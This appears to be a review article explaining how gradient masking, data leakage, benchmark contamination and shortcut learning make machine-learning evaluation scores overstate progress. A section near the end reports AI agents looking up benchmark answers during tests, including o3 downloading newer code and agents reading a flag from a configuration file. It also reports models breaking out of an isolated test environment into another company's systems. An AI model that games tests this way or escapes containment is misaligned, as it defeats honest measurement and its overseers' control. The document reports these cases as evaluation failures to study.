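# Gradient masking, data leakage and shortcut learning: three ways machine-learning evaluations report false progress

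## What a test score and a robustness score claim

Machine-learning researchers judge a model mostly by its test score, which can rise because the model has become better at its task or because of how researchers tested it. An *evaluation artifact* is a feature of the testing that changes a model's score without a matching change in the ability researchers claim for it. Three such artifacts are common in the literature. *Data leakage* occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model by a route that would not exist in real use. *Shortcut learning* occurs when a model learns a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the test but is not the skill the test's designers wanted to measure. *Gradient masking* occurs when harmful inputs exist but the model's gradients (roughly, the slopes an attacker follows) are useless for finding them.

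Leakage and shortcuts usually inflate accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right. Gradient masking inflates robustness, the share it still gets right when somebody tampers with the items. The two scores look alike in a table of results because both are percentages of the same test items, but the evidence behind them is very different.

### Accuracy on new data

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts photographs of animals by species. The team collects labeled examples, each a pair (x, y) of a picture x and its correct label y, and splits them into two parts. It fits the model f on one part, the *training set*. Fitting requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the *loss*. The crudest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training uses a smoother loss, commonly the cross-entropy, which falls gradually as the model puts more probability on the correct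 label. A smooth loss has a useful *gradient*, a list of slopes showing how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each number it depends on. During training, those numbers are the model's internal parameters, and the computer adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the loss. The same arithmetic also yields the gradient with respect to the picture, which attackers use.

The other part of the collection, the *test set*, is not used in training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. It is needed because a program that merely memorized every training picture and its label would be perfect on the training set but might have to guess on any other picture. A *benchmark* is a public contest based on this split. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list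 its parts as a learning problem, a standard dataset already divided for training and evaluation, a metric, and a leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy.

What the team would like to know is the average loss over all the pictures the program might ever meet. Statisticians call this the expected error, or *risk*:

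R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here E stands for the average over the whole population of pairs (x, y). Nobody can observe a whole population, so the team averages over the n test examples it has:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. Like an opinion poll, the estimate may be too high or too low, but it isn't biased in either direction, and it gets more precise as the sample grows. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most √(0.25/n), so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples. About 2,500 test examples bring one standard deviation down to a percentage point, and about 10,000 put the measured error within a point of the true one with 95% confidence. A stricter guarantee that doesn't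 rely on large-sample approximations requires roughly 15,000.

Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out the conditions under which a test score is good evidence about how a model will do on new data *from the same distribution*, and about which of two models will do better on it. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; they must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution; and there must be enough of them. Concluding that the model can "recognize animals" also requires assuming that the benchmark's pictures and labels represent the task well, and a larger test set does nothing to support that assumption. Data leakage violates the first condition, while a shortcut can leave all three intact and still make it wrong to infer the skill from the score.

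### Adversarial examples and robust risk

A model can score very well on average and still fail badly on some inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such inputs to two research groups. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by maliciously changing its input. Christian Szegedy's group independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term *adversarial example* for an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The changed picture may look identical to the original to a person.

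The stated limit is the *perturbation budget*, written ε. For images, it commonly means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker make each value brighter or darker by at most 8. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the correct answer "dog" would count as an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also argue, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that no experiment can fairly contradict a defense (any method meant to make a model robust) until it comes with a precise statement of what the attacker may do. They concede that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but keep them because a model that fails under so narrow an attack will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

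Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attacker into the definition of risk. Before the model sees x, the attacker may add any allowed change δ:

R_ε(f) = E[max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

The inner maximum in the formula is the worst loss that any allowed change to a picture can produce, and the risk is the average of these worst losses over the population. With the 0-or-1 loss, the inner maximum is 1 if at least one allowed change causes an error and 0 otherwise. One minus this risk is then the *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs for which no allowed change causes an error. Leaving the picture unchanged is always allowed, so robust accuracy cannot exceed *clean accuracy*, the share of unmodified inputs that the model classifies correctly.

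In practice, robust accuracy is often far lower than clean accuracy, even for models trained to resist attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares such models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their clean accuracy ranges from 82% to 94%, but their robust accuracy is only 27% to 64%. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

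### Why an attack can only bound robustness

The phrase "as measured by" matters there. The outer average in the formula is no harder to sample than before, but each picture has too many allowed versions to find the inner maximum by trying them all. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8 leaves up to 17 possible values for each, so one picture can have up to 17 to the power 3,072 allowed versions, a figure with more than 3,700 digits. A general way around the search also seems unlikely. As Brau and colleagues recount, a complete check of whether an ordinary network is robust at a given input is NP-complete, which means that the computing time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case.

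Evaluators therefore search, and an *attack* is a search procedure. The workhorse is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts at or near the original picture and repeats one step:

x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇ loss(f(x_now), y)))

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the picture, α is a small step size, and Π moves the result back inside the budget if the step has left it. Despite its name, the procedure increases the loss. After some number of steps, the evaluator checks whether the model now gives a wrong answer.

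Suppose that some attack, by whatever method, returns the change δ_A for the picture x, and that δ_A respects the budget. It is then one of the changes over which the formula takes the maximum, so

loss(f(x + δ_A), y) ≤ max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Because this holds for every picture, it also holds for the average. The measured risk is therefore at most the true robust risk, so **measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy**. The argument assumes only that the attack stays within the budget, so even a useless attack gives a valid upper bound, though a higher one than a strong attack gives.

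Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that test loss is an unbiased estimate of risk, whereas the loss under an attack is "biased downwards". They call the gap between true and measured risk the model's *obscurity* to that attack. A reported robust accuracy contains two errors. The first is sampling error, which can go either way and shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from the attack's incomplete search. It always overstates robustness, and adding more test pictures does not reduce it.

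The size of the search error is usually unknown, because measuring it requires the true maximum. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, therefore had to grade a weak attack against a stronger one. For small networks, though, an exact answer is possible. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed the question of whether a harmful change exists as a set of equations and inequalities that an optimization program can solve exactly. For some MNIST networks, they obtained, for every digit in the test set, either a harmful change or a proof that none exists. The table gives their results, converted from error rates, for four networks of the same design, each trained for its own budget, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

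| Budget ε | Robust accuracy according to PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD is nearly right at the smallest perturbation budget, but it misses a harmful change for almost one digit in ten at the largest, even though this was a respectable attack on networks with only a few thousand units.

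Mądry and colleagues found some evidence in PGD's favor. When they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss that such methods rarely reach might exist, and similar results from one kind of search cannot rule that out.

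Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A *certificate* is a proof that no allowed change to a particular input can alter the model's answer, and *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds such a proof. Robust accuracy may be higher, because the verifier can fail to find a proof even when the model is robust on that input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for its models, and notes that the second can never fall below the first. Robust accuracy lies between the two, and the gap is sometimes wide. For another of their MNIST networks, at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues could only place robust accuracy between about 69% and 86%, because their solver ran out of time on many digits.

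### A claim about an average and a claim that nothing exists

To report 95% accuracy is to claim that the model is usually right, and a sample is the natural evidence for that claim. The claim allows for some errors, and one more misclassified image barely changes the figure.

To count a picture as robust is to claim that no harmful change to it exists anywhere in the allowed region. The evidence is that a search found none. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and they illustrate why random testing cannot establish it with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so the system will almost certainly look identical to one that never fails. The difference is negligible for a claim about averages, but it matters a great deal when someone is deliberately looking for the failure.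 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way through a defense, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

A robust accuracy of, say, 60% combines the two kinds of claim, because it averages many separate claims that no working perturbation exists for a given picture. This makes it hard to refute. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a single counterexample refutes a certificate but not a reported robust accuracy, which already allows for some failures. This is true of the percentage, but one working perturbation for a picture in the 60% still shows that the evaluator should not have counted that picture as robust.

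How strongly a failed search for adversarial examples supports a claim of robustness depends on how good the search was. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have detected adversarial examples if the model had any, which seems the right question and is often easier to reason about than robustness itself. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with attacks on text, concludes that a successful attack is enough to prove vulnerability, but that researchers should report a failed attack together with the search procedure used. But according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), "robust accuracy" became a popular name for accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps, so the term now denotes both the quantity in the formula and the result of one attempt to measure it.

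A robustness score also depends on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack* the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients. In a *black-box attack* the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or prepares the changes on another model and hopes they work on this one too. Carlini and colleagues hold that evaluators should normally assume full access and should also mount an *adaptive attack*, designed for the particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. Even the best off-the-shelf attack is weak evidence of robustness when run with its default settings, because its makers tuned it against earlier defenses and it may work badly on a new one.

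## Data leakage: how test answers reach the model

A test score is evidence of how a model will perform on new data only if the model is independent of the test set, and data leakage breaks that independence. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (whatever the model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on what the model is for. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from patients' use of blood-pressure drugs. A doctor seeing a new patient would not have that information, and if the patient already takes the drugs, there is little left to predict. If the task were to predict strokes among people already under treatment,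 using the same drug data would be legitimate. Kaufman and colleagues therefore begin by stating the modeling goal explicitly. They recommend a "learn-predict separation", which separates the information the model learns from and what it must predict.

### Eight types of leak and a case from political science

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leaks into eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart: having no separate test set, preprocessing both sets together (to fill in missing values, for example), using both to choose the model's input columns, and leaving duplicate records in both. The fifth is an illegitimate input, such as the blood-pressure drugs. In the other three, the test set does not match the scientific claim. A forecasting model may have trained on data from later than its test data. Training and test records may depend on each other, as in a study that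 claimed to detect gene mutations in new patients but tested on other tissue images from patients in the training set. The test sample may also be biased, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan broaden the term "leakage" to include sampling bias because it also overstates performance, and they acknowledge that earlier work did not count it. Leaving out hard cases makes the test easier but gives the model no information about the answers. If leakage requires such information to reach the model, sampling bias is a different kind of evaluation artifact.

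Their survey gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The true number is certainly higher, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. These counts do not give a rate for science as a whole, and rates vary widely between reviews. A review of legal prediction found such problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one review of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

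Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses in one field, civil war prediction. Researchers there compare models by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case (a place and period in which a war broke out) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Several papers had reported that complex models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method based on a weighted sum of the inputs.

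Twelve papers had a proper train-test split and shared all their code and data. Four of them contained leaks, and these were the only four to claim that complex models beat simple ones. One paper filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the other their lead shrank from 0.14 AUC to 0.01. The leaks also helped the simple models, but complex models fit spurious patterns more easily, so leakage produced a false ranking as well as inflated scores. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught any of the errors by reading the papers alone.

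### How much each kind of leak adds

To compare how much different types of leakage matter, Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured their effects on 2,047 datasets, all tables in which each row has a yes-or-no outcome. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 input columns. Most of the experiments used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Roth ran every analysis once correctly and once with a single deliberate leak, using the same splits, and calculated the difference in AUC.

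The leak that textbooks warn about most was nearly harmless. Many methods need each column rescaled to a common average and spread, and the rule is to calculate the rescaling from the training rows alone. Breaking this rule did not measurably change AUC. None of the similar preprocessing steps Roth tested raised AUC by more than 0.005, and a chain of three lowered it by 0.007. Such small effects are expected, because a column's average over 1,900 rows barely changes when a fifth of them are removed, and it contains no information about the outcomes.

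Choosing a model by its test score is a different matter. Suppose that K models are equally good, with true score s, and that each measured score is s plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. A researcher who reports only the best of them can expect to report

E[best of K] = s + c_K · σ

where c_K is about 1.5 for ten models and 2.5 for a hundred. The bonus is pure luck, and it shrinks as the test set grows because σ does.

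Roth found inflated scores of this kind in 92% of datasets. Reporting the best of ten *seeds* (the numbers that start a program's random choices) added 0.045 AUC on average, and picking the best of ten model configurations by test score added 0.040. The gain from choosing among seeds varied, however. In a second experiment, ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests and a hundred added 0.026, while logistic regression gained nothing because it produces the same model every time.

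Part of the 0.040 gain from choosing among configurations is real improvement, because Roth's correct procedure picked one configuration at random and some configurations are better than others. Roth separates real improvement from luck by assuming that differences between seeds are all noise. By that estimate, luck accounts for roughly 90% of the gain at the median dataset size, but only 8% at 100,000 rows, where the total gain is still 0.035. Picking the configuration with the best test score is still bad practice on a dataset that large, but it adds only about 0.003 of false AUC.

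Duplicated rows help a model more when it can memorize more. With 10% duplication, the more flexible models gained between 0.013 and 0.026. The standardized effect was largest for unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly, and smallest for naive Bayes, a simple method that summarizes each column separately. *Oversampling*, the common practice of adding copies of rows from a rare class to give that class more weight in training, had a much larger effect when done before splitting the data. It then puts copies of the same row in both the training and test sets, which inflated AUC by 0.247 on samples of 50 rows and by 0.069 on samples of 2,000.

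When data has a time order, the usual random split lets a model train on records that come later than the ones it is tested on. Roth compared random splits with splits that train on earlier data and test on later data, using training sets of equal size. Random splits gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average across 14 datasets with real timestamps. But only 8 of the 14 showed any inflation, and its size varied a lot. For credit-card fraud, it was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 on the full 284,000. Ninety-two datasets of exchange rates, where past prices should be of little use, showed no inflation. I put less weight on the 0.023 average than on Roth's other averages, which are based on hundreds or thousands of datasets.

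*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports a smaller controlled comparison of five leaks across eight datasets and three kinds of model, with 600 paired runs in total. One of the leaks came from *target encoding*, which replaces a category such as a postal code with the average outcome of the rows in that category. If that average includes test rows, each test row's own answer becomes part of its input. Sharma used random categories with no relation to the outcome, so any gain had to come from the leak. The leak raised logistic regression's AUC by 0.059 with about two rows per category, but by only 0.006 with fifty, because each answer was then a fiftieth of the average.

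| Leak | AUC added, Roth | AUC added, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling on all data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Target encoding on all data | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Choosing input columns on all data | 0.001 (few columns), 0.018 (many) | 0.019 |
| Duplicated rows | 0.013 to 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Best of ten configurations by test score | 0.040 | not measured |
| Best of ten seeds | 0.045 | not measured |
| Random split of time-ordered data | 0.023 | not measured |

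The two studies agree well, even on the choice of input columns. Sharma had added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each dataset, and Roth also found a substantial effect under those conditions. Leaks of outcomes or whole test rows matter, but leaks of only input averages mostly don't. Both studies cover only tabular data and mostly classical models, so the numbers may not transfer to images or text.

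Sharma found no inflation from filling in missing values in the training and test rows together, but the same step invalidated the main findings of the civil war papers. These results do not necessarily conflict. Sharma removed a random 20% of the values and replaced them with column medians, and a method that fills in far more values, or uses the outcome to do so, can leak much more. An auditor therefore has to ask what information about the test rows a preprocessing step passes on, because the step's name is a poor guide to its danger.

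### A leak that leaves the score unchanged

Heavy leakage does not always inflate the score. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined public collections of brain scans on which researchers routinely report more than 98% accuracy at recognizing tumors. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. The team trained nine kinds of neural network and scored them with and without those test images. Removing the images raised balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) by 0.009 on average and barely changed it for the best networks.

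Vangala and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The duplicated images may be no easier than the rest, the networks may not have trained long enough to memorize individual images, or the task may be so easy that memorizing doesn't help. They tested the first possibility with two models that had never trained on these collections, but one did better on the duplicated images than on the rest and the other did worse.

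The benchmark has other leaks, so the stable score does not show that its results are reliable. One source of the collection contains 3,064 image slices from 233 patients. Of the 201 test images that the team could trace to it, 95.5% had another slice from the same patient in the training set. The images left after removing the twins are therefore probably not independent of the training data either, and comparing them with the twins cannot show how a model would score on a fully clean test.

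The images without tumors also came from a different source than most of the other images. A simple model using only file properties, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, distinguished images with tumors from those without with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best network, which used the scans themselves, reached 0.989. The networks don't receive file properties as input, but they may learn to detect visual traces of the source, which would be a shortcut rather than a leak.

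### Contamination of language-model benchmarks

A researcher can check what a model trained on when the data is a table of 1,900 rows. Large language models first train on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and outsiders usually cannot inspect it. Leakage that affects such a model's benchmark score is called *contamination*. The usual remedy is to keep the test items private, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this closes only one of five routes, which they order by the remedy that each one defeats.

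| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy that fails | Remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | | Keeping items out of the training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Keeping items private | Controlling sources, or combining several in one item |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | Controlling sources | Asking about matters unresolved when training ended |
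| Distributional | The pattern that such items follow | Writing new items after training ended | Altering items while preserving the skill they require |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Every remedy applied to training data | Isolating the test and reviewing what the model did |

A private medical benchmark written from published case reports is an example of derivative contamination, since the model may have trained on the reports. In temporal contamination, an item might ask the model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, even though the model trained on text written after the discovery. In distributional contamination, a model may solve new word problems because they follow a familiar template, then fail when somebody changes the names and numbers. Unlike the other kinds, this involves no leaked answer, and it is hard to distinguish from shortcut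 learning.

The scheme makes a claim like "we used a private test set" easy to assess, but its boundaries are less firm than the table suggests. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders apply it to published evaluations. Their median agreement across the items they coded was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of their disagreement about acquired contamination was over whether the category applied at all. After a third person settled the disagreements, none of the 38 documents was judged to address all five types.

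### Models that write out the test

Direct contamination is usually hard to prove, because a high score may simply reflect skill. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports more direct evidence from *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models produced other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question and reference answer matched the test's and appeared nowhere in the input.

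By this measure, 96% of HumanEval (programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) had leaked to Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9%, 0% and 0.8%. The researchers then recomputed the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | Average score | With leaked items marked wrong |
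|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when leaked items are marked wrong, but the second column doesn't estimate its ability. Marking these items wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them without having seen them, and it takes ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to under 4. ERNIE would still be in first place if it could have earned about 70% of the lost credit without having seen the items, which is plausible for problems this old and easy. The test does establish that the items were in the training data and that ERNIE's score on them is nearly worthless as evidence of its ability. It also shows that two competitive models, Hy3-preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gain little from the leaked items this method can detect, since they lose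 only 1.3 and 1.5 points.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

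Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

OpenAI also found contamination. It had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original repairs or problem descriptions, in places word for word. The questioning model had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used a further model to check the strong cases of contamination for such leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand.

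The two faults make each other worse. When a test demands an unstated detail, a model that remembers the original fix passes where a skilled programmer fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included an unstated setting, "edit_only", from a later version of the software. Further gains near the top of the scale were therefore likely to come from memory. But OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added overall, and its evidence does not imply that the earlier gains were false.

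### Answers found during the test

The same benchmark can also leak answers during the test. An *agent*, a language model that uses tools over many steps, can look up how the project's programmers fixed the problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found OpenAI's o3 model doing this by downloading a newer version of the software. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose solution is a secret string, agents found published walkthroughs online, and CAISI once found the string itself in a configuration file the agents could access. Agents can find answers in these ways even if the training data contained none of them, as when the benchmark is newer than the model.

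The effect of leakage varies. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that agents succeeded through such lookups in at least 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs and 0.3% of its Cybench runs. Leaks that small hardly affect a score. But these figures are lower bounds from late 2025, and only the more capable models in the Cybench runs succeeded this way, so newer agents may well do it more often.

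Exposure to test answers is far greater when the questions are widely available online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-searching agents on six sets of medical questions. On one older set, MedMCQA, the main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it had seen the answer, its accuracy was usually above 95%, but only 73% on the difficult MedXpertQA set.

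Wang and colleagues estimate the resulting inflation at up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Web access as a whole raised accuracy on those questions from 15% to 25%, so most of the gain probably came from legitimate research. The estimate assumes that leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult, which is doubtful. On MedQA, the agent scored lower on questions where its searches found benchmark-related pages (88% against 93%), perhaps because it searches longer when a question is hard.

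The obvious precaution is to cut the agent off from the answers. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organization Epoch AI blocks network access in its own runs and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the repair. Isolation can still fail against a capable agent. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key there. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and a single incident doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary evaluation.

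## Shortcut learning: passing the test without the intended skill

A model can pass a test without using the intended skill even when there is no leakage. For example, a network that correctly labels photographs of cows may be detecting the grass, in which case it fails on a cow standing on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected similar cases from computer vision, language processing and other fields, and argued that many of them share an underlying cause, shortcut learning.

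### Stars, moons and four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like.

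The researchers sort decision rules into four levels, according to which data the rules work on:

1. Some rules fail even on the training pictures. Answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel is one, since moons contain white pixels too.
2. Some rules fit the training pictures but fail on new ones from the same distribution, as when a network has memorized its examples.
3. Shortcuts also work on new pictures from the same distribution, but fail when the pictures change systematically. Location is a shortcut here, and so is counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
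4. The intended rule, which uses shape, works on the changed pictures as well.

An ordinary test set cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule if both give the right answer on every item. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* points out that location and shape are equally valid solutions to the training task, so there is no reason to expect a network to learn shape rather than location. People expect it because they would use shape themselves. A network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have taken the location shortcut.

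### Why the score is right and the conclusion wrong

This experiment had no data leakage. The test pictures were new, and the high score was an accurate estimate of how the network would do on more pictures of the same kind. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network recognizes shapes, or that it will work on pictures with a different layout.

Suppose that some cue, such as location, points to the correct answer on a share p of the test items. If the model is right on a share a of those items and on a share b of the rest, then

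accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · b

A model that follows only the cue has a = 1 and b = 0, so its accuracy is p. For the stars and moons, p is 1 on the original test and about 1/2 when the positions are random. Only items where the cue points to the wrong answer can reveal the shortcut, and an ordinary test set may contain few or none.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines shortcuts. An input feature is relevant if it serves to solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the answer is *spurious*, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. What counts as spurious therefore depends on the task. The background of a bird photo is irrelevant if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify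 birds by habitat.

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. *World-induced* correlations also exist outside the dataset; for example, waterbirds are on water more often than other birds. *Sampling-induced* correlations come from the way people collected the data, for example if only the waterbird photographs had a photographer's signature. Models use both kinds because training rewards a low loss however the model achieves it, and the spurious feature is often easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. Larger models can also learn shortcuts, since they can memorize the few training examples that contradict the shortcut.

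### X-ray models that recognize the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

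Even without the Indiana results, the network's AUC scores gave a warning sign. The AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, both far below the 0.931 for the two together. The combined figure can be higher because AUC compares every pneumonia image with every image without pneumonia, including those from the other hospital. If the test images have the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, in about 73% of these pairs the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other one from the NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861.

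A network trained to recognize the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but covering it would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the pneumonia models exploited this, Zech and colleagues assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. All five had the same overall pneumonia rate, but the share of pneumonia cases from each system varied.

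| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the internal test, but its performance at Indiana did not improve. It is less certain whether the models got worse at Indiana, because that collection contains only 39 pneumonia images and each of its figures could be off by almost 0.1. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC at Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on just one of them (0.725 and 0.756), so combining the data did not visibly harm the model's real skill. It did make the internal score a poor measure of that skill.

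Models for detecting COVID-19 had an even stronger cue to use. Several research teams had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on images from elsewhere. A shortcut could explain this drop, but so could a harder second test or a different definition of the disease. The researchers therefore tried simpler networks and a stricter definition of a positive image, and the drop remained. They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the model's predictions toward the diagnosis that each marker usually accompanied, and by more than swapping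 random patches of the same size did.

Removing the known cues may not prevent shortcut learning. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, the researchers eliminated large age differences between the groups and cropped the images to the lungs, but their networks still learned to use differences between the data sources.

### When a cue is a leak, a shortcut or both

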